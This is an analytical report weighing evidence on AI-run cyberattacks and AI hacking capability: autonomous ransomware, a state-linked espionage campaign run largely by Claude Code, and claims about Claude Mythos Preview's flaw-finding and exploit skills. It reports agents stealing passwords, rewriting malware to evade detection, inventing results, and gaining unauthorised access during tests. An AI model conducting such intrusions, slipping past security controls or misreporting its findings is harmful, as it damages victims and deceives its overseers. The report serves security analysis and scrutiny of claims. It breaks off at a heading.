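In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent, which it named JadePuffer. The agent scouted the target, stole passwords, moved through the network and destroyed data with nobody directing it, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, noted that the agent lost the data it had encrypted, so paying the ransom could not have recovered it. In November, Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reported that the group behind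 the Aur0ra ransomware had given AI agents stolen passwords and let them work towards full control of victims' networks.

The most detailed evidence comes from an attack on schools in the UK by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. Baciu analysed the attack for the security company Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools* and concluded that a person had run some parts and an AI model had probably run others. The main clue was timing. When a command failed, the attacker's next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command for a different tool. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, as it might if a person was choosing the tasks and leaving the retries to a model. One command also contained mistakes about a backup product that are typical of a model writing from memory without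 the manual.

An attacker with prepared scripts might also switch tools quickly, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer and couldn't tell which model was involved, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the victim's network. But this is far better evidence than a label on a group, because it describes what happened in one attack and includes the observations behind the judgement.

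Martin Zugec, who contributed to the Bitdefender research, had been among the critics in 2025, when he complained of an obsession with "fictional threats" at the expense of basic security. The research is compatible with his complaint, because apart from the encryption program, the 3AM attacker relied on legitimate tools, mostly built into Windows, and Baciu found nothing new in the methods. Defenders who watched for unusual use of those tools could have caught the attack whether or not AI was involved.

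### How common it is

The published AI cases are few compared with the number of attacks. Ransomware groups claimed a record 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research company Comparitech (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). The known AI cases are a minimum, since investigators can't analyse every attack as closely as Bitdefender analysed this one. But the record doesn't show that AI caused the growth. The previous year also set a record, and Malwarebytes judged that people still ran most intrusions that year.

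AI companies can see how attackers use their models, which investigators at a victim's premises seldom can. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified the techniques that attackers had used Anthropic's models for. Their work covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to the announcement, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). These records cover one company's models and all kinds of hacking, so they can't show what share of ransomware attacks used AI.

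Surveys have produced figures similar to the withdrawn one. Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reported that two thirds of victims believed AI had made the attack on them more effective. Victims know what an attack did to them, but usually not what software the attacker used. CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* in October 2026, but "linked" could cover anything from an AI-written email to an attack like JadePuffer.

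Some specialists expect the largest changes still to come. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026), Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI called the past few years of ransomware "stagnant" and predicted that AI would change the techniques significantly within a year. Testing this prediction would require counting individual attacks using fixed categories. Baciu's would be a reasonable start: AI wrote the malware, AI helped people build their tools, or AI operated the intrusion itself. Attacks that investigators can't classify would need their own category, which could be large. If AI had operated 30 of a hypothetical 1,000 attacks, people had operated 600 and 370 were unclear, investigators could say only that AI had operated between 3% and 40% of them.

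## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Two weeks after MIT took down its ransomware paper, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an AI-run attack based on the company's own records of Claude use. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it named GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a "handful" of them.

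Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post with the same title, the company said humans had made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Many security specialists thought the report exaggerated what the AI had done, or complained that they had no way to check.

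### The division of labour

The attackers first built a framework, software that passed tasks to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected them to hacking tools. An operator then entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for security flaws, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once inside a network, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. The operator approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and the final choice of data to take.

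According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some coverage omitted this limit. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described "the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the attack still needed a human operator, and "that's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

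### Ninety per cent of what?

Anthropic has applied the 80–90% figure to several things. The full report describes it as a share of "tactical work" and puts the human share of "total effort" at 10% to 20%. The shorter post describes it as a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave two more versions at a congressional hearing in December 2025, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He spoke of 80% to 90% of the work that had previously required humans, and his written testimony referred to the campaign's tasks. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, but published no calculation.

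These quantities can differ widely. The following numbers are invented, and describe one attack on one target.

| What is counted | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1,980 | 20 | 99% |
| Hours of work during the attack | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Decisions that could ruin the operation | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Hours of work, including preparation | 9 | 11 | 45% |

The last row assumes that people spent 300 hours building the framework and used it on 30 targets, which adds ten hours of human work per target. All four percentages are correct, so "90% autonomous" means little without a stated denominator.

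Anthropic's figure fits some of these measures better than others. The full report compares Claude's time with the operator's in two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting information from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%. Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator implies a similar share, ten elevenths or 91%.

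Neither calculation includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Both also count Claude's mistakes as work. If Claude spends an hour producing a list of false passwords, its share of the effort goes up, although the attackers have gained nothing. Two to ten minutes also seems too short for an operator to validate Claude's claims carefully, so either the examples leave out some of the checking or the operators did less than they needed to.

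The number of decisions is ambiguous too. "Campaign" here seems to mean the attack on a single target, so 30 targets could have required as many as 180 decisions, or fewer if many attacks failed early. The count also doesn't measure how hard the decisions were. An operator who approves whatever Claude suggests contributes much less than one who spots a false result and sends Claude back to work.

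Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure because it is still hard to join complex stages of an attack without human checks. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she said the case looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy". But she described Claude doing the technical steps while people supervised the critical decisions, which is close to Anthropic's own description, so much of this disagreement is about what to call the arrangement.

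Anthropic treated the speed of the activity as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Its shorter post originally claimed "thousands of requests per second", but the next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing each request, so it is good evidence of automation. But ordinary scripts also work faster than people, so speed alone can't show how much the model was deciding.

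### Nothing for defenders to check

Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the address of a computer the attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations can use them to check whether the same attacker has broken into their systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic's report had none, so defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, who had led the criticism of the ransomware paper, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained no "actionable intelligence".

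The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with a more detailed one that the security company Volexity had released a month earlier about another suspected Chinese group. Volexity included indicators and explained why it thought the group used language models, citing the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions.

Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing helps those partners defend themselves but doesn't let anyone else test the company's account.

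Indicators could help a victim confirm that GTG-1002 had broken in, but they wouldn't show whether Claude or a person had chosen each step, so they would have settled less than some critics implied. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence that bears more directly on the AI's role: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic has these records, or at least the part that passed through Claude, but outsiders don't.

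Anthropic published more in its September 2026 report on misuse, which has a section for indicators of compromise in a Russian espionage case and names the malware involved. It is unclear whether the earlier criticism prompted this.

### Ordinary tools and few successes

Beaumont also objected that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing software, such as network scanners and password crackers, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The company saw the AI system's coordination of these tools as the new element. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed in Live Science, calling the attacks themselves "trivial" but the largely self-directed coordination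 frightening.

The group's use of ordinary tools is therefore a good reason to doubt that Claude gave it new methods, but not to doubt that Claude saved it labour. It is harder to tell how much labour existing automation would have saved. Mitrokotsa thought that ordinary scripts and frameworks could achieve similar efficiencies, and Easterly noted that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had speeded up. Anthropic's ten-person estimate addresses this question, but it is a judgement about what a team would have needed, with no measured baseline of skilled hackers using conventional automation.

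The low success rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic didn't say how many intrusions it meant by "a handful". If it was five, the group succeeded against one target in six. Murray suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain the failures. He may be right, but human hackers also fail against well-defended organisations. A low rate may not matter much to an attacker if each attempt takes little work. Suppose a ten-person team attacks three organisations and breaks into two, while one operator with AI attacks 30 and breaks into five. The operator succeeds far less often but has more victims, with a tenth of the staff.

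Murray was also wary because the attackers seemed to have got more reliable work out of Claude Code than people usually get from such tools, which often produce refusals, flattery and invented answers. But Anthropic didn't claim Claude had been reliable, and the attackers had built special software around it and checked its output. An ordinary user's experience is a poor guide to what a well-funded team can get from the same model.

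Some independent evidence also suggested that AI agents could do this kind of work. Michael Coates, an investor and former chief information security officer, told the December hearing about new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers at finding flaws in a live network. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened in September.

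### Doubts about China and about motives

Klein attributed the campaign to China because its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier state-sponsored groups, and because its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because other countries share the time zone and an attacker can imitate a schedule. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry who was unfamiliar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

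Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they might have wanted publicity. Graham thought they used Claude simply because American models were the best available. He argued that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy Anthropic already favoured.

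Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so both companies had an interest in the argument. Anthropic could also benefit from a story that makes Claude look powerful, and its report recommended AI for defence. But Anthropic was also admitting that spies had used its product to break into real organisations, and that it had taken up to two weeks to notice after the first confirmed attack.

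### Specialists who believed the account

Several people with long experience of state hacking found the report credible. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said at a security conference in March 2026 that the attack had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Paul Nakasone, who had led both the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command, was already asking what to do about such attacks, and that he expected AI to bring "tremendous advances" in defence as well. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told The Star that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, but that people still directed key elements.

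These judgements are useful evidence that the account is technically plausible, since people who have run or studied such operations would probably notice if it described something impossible, but they are weaker evidence for the details. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, found much of the story believable but thought Anthropic had probably overstated it, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

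### What Congress and governments added

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) carefully described the campaign in its headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Three weeks later, Graham gave Anthropic's account under oath and added a few details, such as how long the company had taken to detect the campaign. He also repeated the ten-person estimate, which Klein had given to CyberScoop in November. His testimony was not independent confirmation, because he was describing Anthropic's own investigation of its private records.

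The discussion also introduced an error about where the targets were. Coates described targets across the United States, and Lee wrote of about 30 US targets in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Graham's written testimony had referred to systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies. A Wall Street Journal article recorded in the AI Incident Database reported that the group had not successfully breached the US government, and that Anthropic wouldn't say whether the group had targeted any part of it.

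No victim is known to have come forward, and no government is known to have published its own findings. When Gabbard (2026), then US director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March, the only example of AI-assisted hacking was an extortion case from August 2025. The omission doesn't mean the agencies rejected Anthropic's account, but it leaves the account without public support from the people best placed to check the link to China. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) said the campaign had "settled a question that had been theoretical", and cited Anthropic's own report for what had happened.

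### Later intrusions

Evidence from 2026 has strengthened the broader claim that AI agents can carry out most stages of an intrusion. Some of it comes from investigators who don't sell the models, including Sysdig, which described the JadePuffer ransomware, and Bitdefender, which analysed the attack on UK schools. Other evidence comes from accidents during security tests. Shortly after OpenAI reported one such breach, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar saw OpenAI's case mainly as a failure to contain a test, but both disclosures show that models can break into real systems.

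Such attacks were not yet typical in the months after the report. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the 832 banned accounts they studied, or 6.5%, had used AI to move between systems inside a victim's network. Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, and dozens of attackers rated as medium risk each used about as many. Guru and colleagues still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had used an AI agent to link the techniques together.

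By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and this supports part of Anthropic's account. The report also covers criminals and lone individuals, and CyberScoop highlighted an operation by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits. These cases support Anthropic's 2025 prediction that groups with less experience and fewer resources could mount such attacks, though the company selected them as the most notable it had found.

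People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in these operations. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers' systems. Anthropic wrote that AI agents had performed "nearly all of the work", but again did not specify whether that meant commands, hours or decisions.

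## Claude Mythos Preview and the size of its advance in hacking

The spies in Anthropic's 2025 report had relied on hacking tools that defenders already knew. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown software flaws and work out how to attack them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as "a leap" in both skills. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic therefore decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar models.

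Critics disputed how much better the model was at hacking than existing models and tools, though few denied that it was good at it. Kapoor and colleagues had raised the same question of marginal risk about open models in 2024.

### A flaw and a working attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working method for misusing it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares an exploit to a lockpick made to take advantage of a flaw in a lock's design.

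A flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, shows the difference between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports that part of the system copied up to 400 bytes of incoming data into a space with room for only 96. Anyone who notices this has found the vulnerability, but to take over the machine, an attacker must also make the surplus data overwrite the right parts of memory with the right contents. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit in each message, so Mythos Preview split it across six. The attack was easier than usual because two common defences didn't apply to that part of FreeBSD.

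Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that Anthropic thought would be hard to use in an attack. It also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain complete control.

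The "leap" therefore combines two claims, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A model could be far ahead of its predecessors at exploiting flaws and only a little ahead at finding them.

### Thousands of flaws and 198 manual reviews

The first objection was that outsiders couldn't check the headline count of flaws. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small edit to the document changes the code. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had the same report in April. Until then, outsiders can't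 tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, complained that the model's 244-page technical report gave no count of flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. The word "thousands" appeared in Anthropic's announcements. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the number was an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic assumed that the rest would be similar.

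Anthropic sent the findings that looked most severe to its reviewers first, so the 198 reports in the sample may not represent the others. A random sample of that size would have been large enough, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points on the 89%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that agreement about severity also doesn't show how often the model flagged harmless code. It called the published examples a "highlight reel".

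Anthropic supplied some of the missing figures on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme. It reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. Almost all the reviewers came from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged.

| Findings the model rated high or critical | Number | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
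| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 | 100% |
| Judged to be real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Judged to be high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

The model's severity ratings were therefore less reliable than the 89% agreement in April had suggested. But reviewers had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws, and if they confirmed the same share of all 6,202 findings with these ratings, the total would be nearly 3,900. The claim of "thousands" looks much better supported than it did in April, although it remains an extrapolation. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* noted that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities. The rate of real findings also overstates new discoveries, because Anthropic counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix.

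Even a fully verified count of the flaws Mythos Preview found wouldn't prove a large advance in hacking, because an older or cheaper model might have found many of the same ones.

### AISLE and the small models

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tried to answer that question within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, described giving the faulty FreeBSD code to eight inexpensive models, most of them open. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million input tokens (fragments of words), compared with the $25 Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview.

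A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. Only one of the eight models produced the complete chain of reasoning behind it, and another classified the code as secure.

The main weakness of this test is that AISLE used hindsight to pick out the right piece of code for the models. Carlini and colleagues had run Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Fort acknowledged that the experiments didn't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

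A reader then pointed out a second weakness, which was that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code.

False alarms at that rate would make a model useless for searching a large program. Faulty functions are rare, as toxic molecules are, so false alarms would far outnumber real finds. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because corrected code closely resembles faulty code and so is unusually easy to misjudge. Fort replied that false alarms are why the system around the model, which checks and filters its findings, matters more than the model.

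AISLE's better evidence is the more than 180 flaws its system had found in over 30 projects since mid-2025, which people outside the company had confirmed. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort objected that critics were confusing "toy experiments" on small models with this work. These findings show that AI could find serious flaws in well-tested software before Mythos Preview. But AISLE's system uses a mixture of models, including some of Anthropic's, so the findings don't show that small open models are enough. They also don't show that AISLE would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview.

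Fort conceded more about exploits. When AISLE told the small models about the lack of space in the FreeBSD attack, several proposed plausible workarounds, which AISLE didn't test. None proposed splitting the attack across messages. Fort wrote that this kind of creative engineering set models like Mythos Preview apart.

Both companies stood to gain from their conclusions. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable, and Anthropic intended to sell access once its partners had used up their free credits. flyingpenguin pointed out that these credits made up $100 million of the programme's value, and only $4 million was cash for open-source organisations. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort considers more important than the model. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Fort described such a system as far cheaper than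 relying on the most advanced models. However, AISLE published its transcripts, so outsiders could check its tests more easily than Anthropic's claims about flaws it had not published.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg (2026), who has no such product to sell, reached a similar conclusion. He leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic's programme had offered him access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay he agreed to let somebody else run the model on curl's code and send him the results.

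The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found better or more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools. He thought highly of those tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

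Stenberg is well placed to judge whether a reported flaw in curl matters, but his result is weaker evidence about what Mythos Preview could do elsewhere. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, as he acknowledged. He also didn't know how much computing the run had used. A reader of his post suggested that the model might have found more bugs with better prompting or repeated runs, an elicitation problem that is common in tests of models.

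The next curl release supported that suggestion. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that the release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single update. AISLE had found several of them, including one from 2001. The scan in May had therefore probably missed most of the vulnerabilities in the code. It's unclear whether the model or the way someone used it caused this.

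### Two bugs behind 181 exploits

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

flyingpenguin went through the technical report and found several qualifications. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed them. The test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally confines an attacker. The 181 successes came from 250 runs, a rate of 72.4%, and almost all of them used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from a Washington think tank, later repeated the 72.4% without this qualification.

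The flyingpenguin blog was right that 181 successful runs are not 181 different exploits, but it went too far in calling the advance over earlier models little more than a rounding error. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had picked out the same two bugs as the most promising but couldn't turn them into exploits. The test measured the ability to take that last step, which the blog dismissed as mechanical.

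Showing whether the advance was broad required a test on many different flaws. Two such tests became available within weeks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take full control using 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome | 21 flaws | None with the same setup; one managed 2 with its own software |
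| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code using 898 known flaws in various programs, within two hours | 157 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 |

ExploitBench largely answers the objection to the Firefox figure, because success on 21 different flaws can't come from two lucky bugs. University researchers led the development of both tests. Anthropic had supported the work and ran its own models, but ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts. One ExploitBench author described an exploit that he and another specialist had considered but dismissed as too complex. He said Mythos Preview then carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly". ExploitGym's main test switched off common defences, so the success rate would be lower against most real systems. The comparison between models is still informative, because they all faced the same conditions.

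### A network that nobody was defending

After exploiting one flaw, attackers usually still have to move through a network, collect passwords and reach a particular system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested this in April on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

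Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The test therefore showed little about whether it could attack the equipment. The model was also still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

The most important limit was that the networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

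Some commentary had gone well beyond this. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, withdrew his own statement that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He had inferred from the flaws it found in every major system that it had the powers of an elite state hacking group. He came to think the evidence didn't show that it could combine enough flaws to break into a fully updated Windows or Mac computer, and that iPhones were even harder. He still thought AI had become a very serious matter for computer security.

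### Seven months ahead, and two versions of the model

In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, meaning that its April score was roughly what the trend would have predicted for November. The 90% interval ran from 3 to 13 months, which is good evidence of a real jump but leaves its size uncertain.

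OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people had considered as good as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* had reported in May that outside tests suggested a version of GPT-5.5 was as powerful as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch found two reasons for the disagreement.

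Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal Anthropic version was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version were right about that version, but their conclusion didn't apply to the April one, which was the model in use.

ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that the UK institute tested a newer version of the model in May. The newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a rise from three to six or more almost one time in five. A clearer sign of improvement is that the newer version completed the industrial simulation for the first time, in three of ten attempts. These results came from two different versions,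 although Axios described the model as "already improving on its own".

The other reason was that many early comparisons used benchmarks that were too easy. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on one set of hacking puzzles, even though their scores on harder tests were very different. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became visible only when tests such as ExploitBench appeared. Its exact size is still uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap.

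### More searching or a better searcher?

Epoch found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits a leap in the model's ability, but spending on the search jumped at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had started its own programme. Suppose an organisation spent $10,000 a month on an older model and found ten serious flaws. If it then spent $36,000 and found flaws at the same rate per dollar, it would find 36 with the same model. In practice, extra spending usually finds fewer flaws per dollar because the easy ones are found first, so a better model probably explains part of the rise. The published counts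 can't show how much, because that would require running the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

Firefox offers the nearest thing to such a comparison. By Wiblin's rough count, Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March with the help of Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. Anthropic attributes 271 of the fixes in one release to testing with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had contributed two releases earlier. Opus 4.6 also had the advantage of going first, when there were more easy bugs to find. This difference suggests that Mythos Preview is considerably better at finding bugs as well, but Mozilla may have searched much harder when using it.

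Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Early users disagreed about this. The internet company Cloudflare considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. But the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that about 30% of the findings Anthropic and OpenAI models produced across its products were false at first. The testing company XBOW found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical importance of a flaw. Similarly, the reviewers found that only 62.4% of its high and critical severity ratings were justified.

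Epoch also treated curl as evidence that earlier tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl's code. That inference looked reasonable in early June, but curl's next release had a record number of fixes, which weakened it.

### The attack on HAWK

The strongest later evidence of discovery came from cryptography, where a flaw can lie in a scheme's mathematics rather than its code. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to resist forgery by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000 in usage costs.

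Halving the strength of a key reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break the key. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make the attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Their withdrawal is unusually good confirmation that the attack worked, because they knew the scheme well and had reason to defend it. It also avoids the arguments over severity that surround many software bugs. The attack shows that the model could help find something specialists had missed. It doesn't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because nobody gave another model the same time, money and human help. The attack also didn't endanger any existing system,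 because nobody had deployed HAWK.

### Curl's verdict in the autumn

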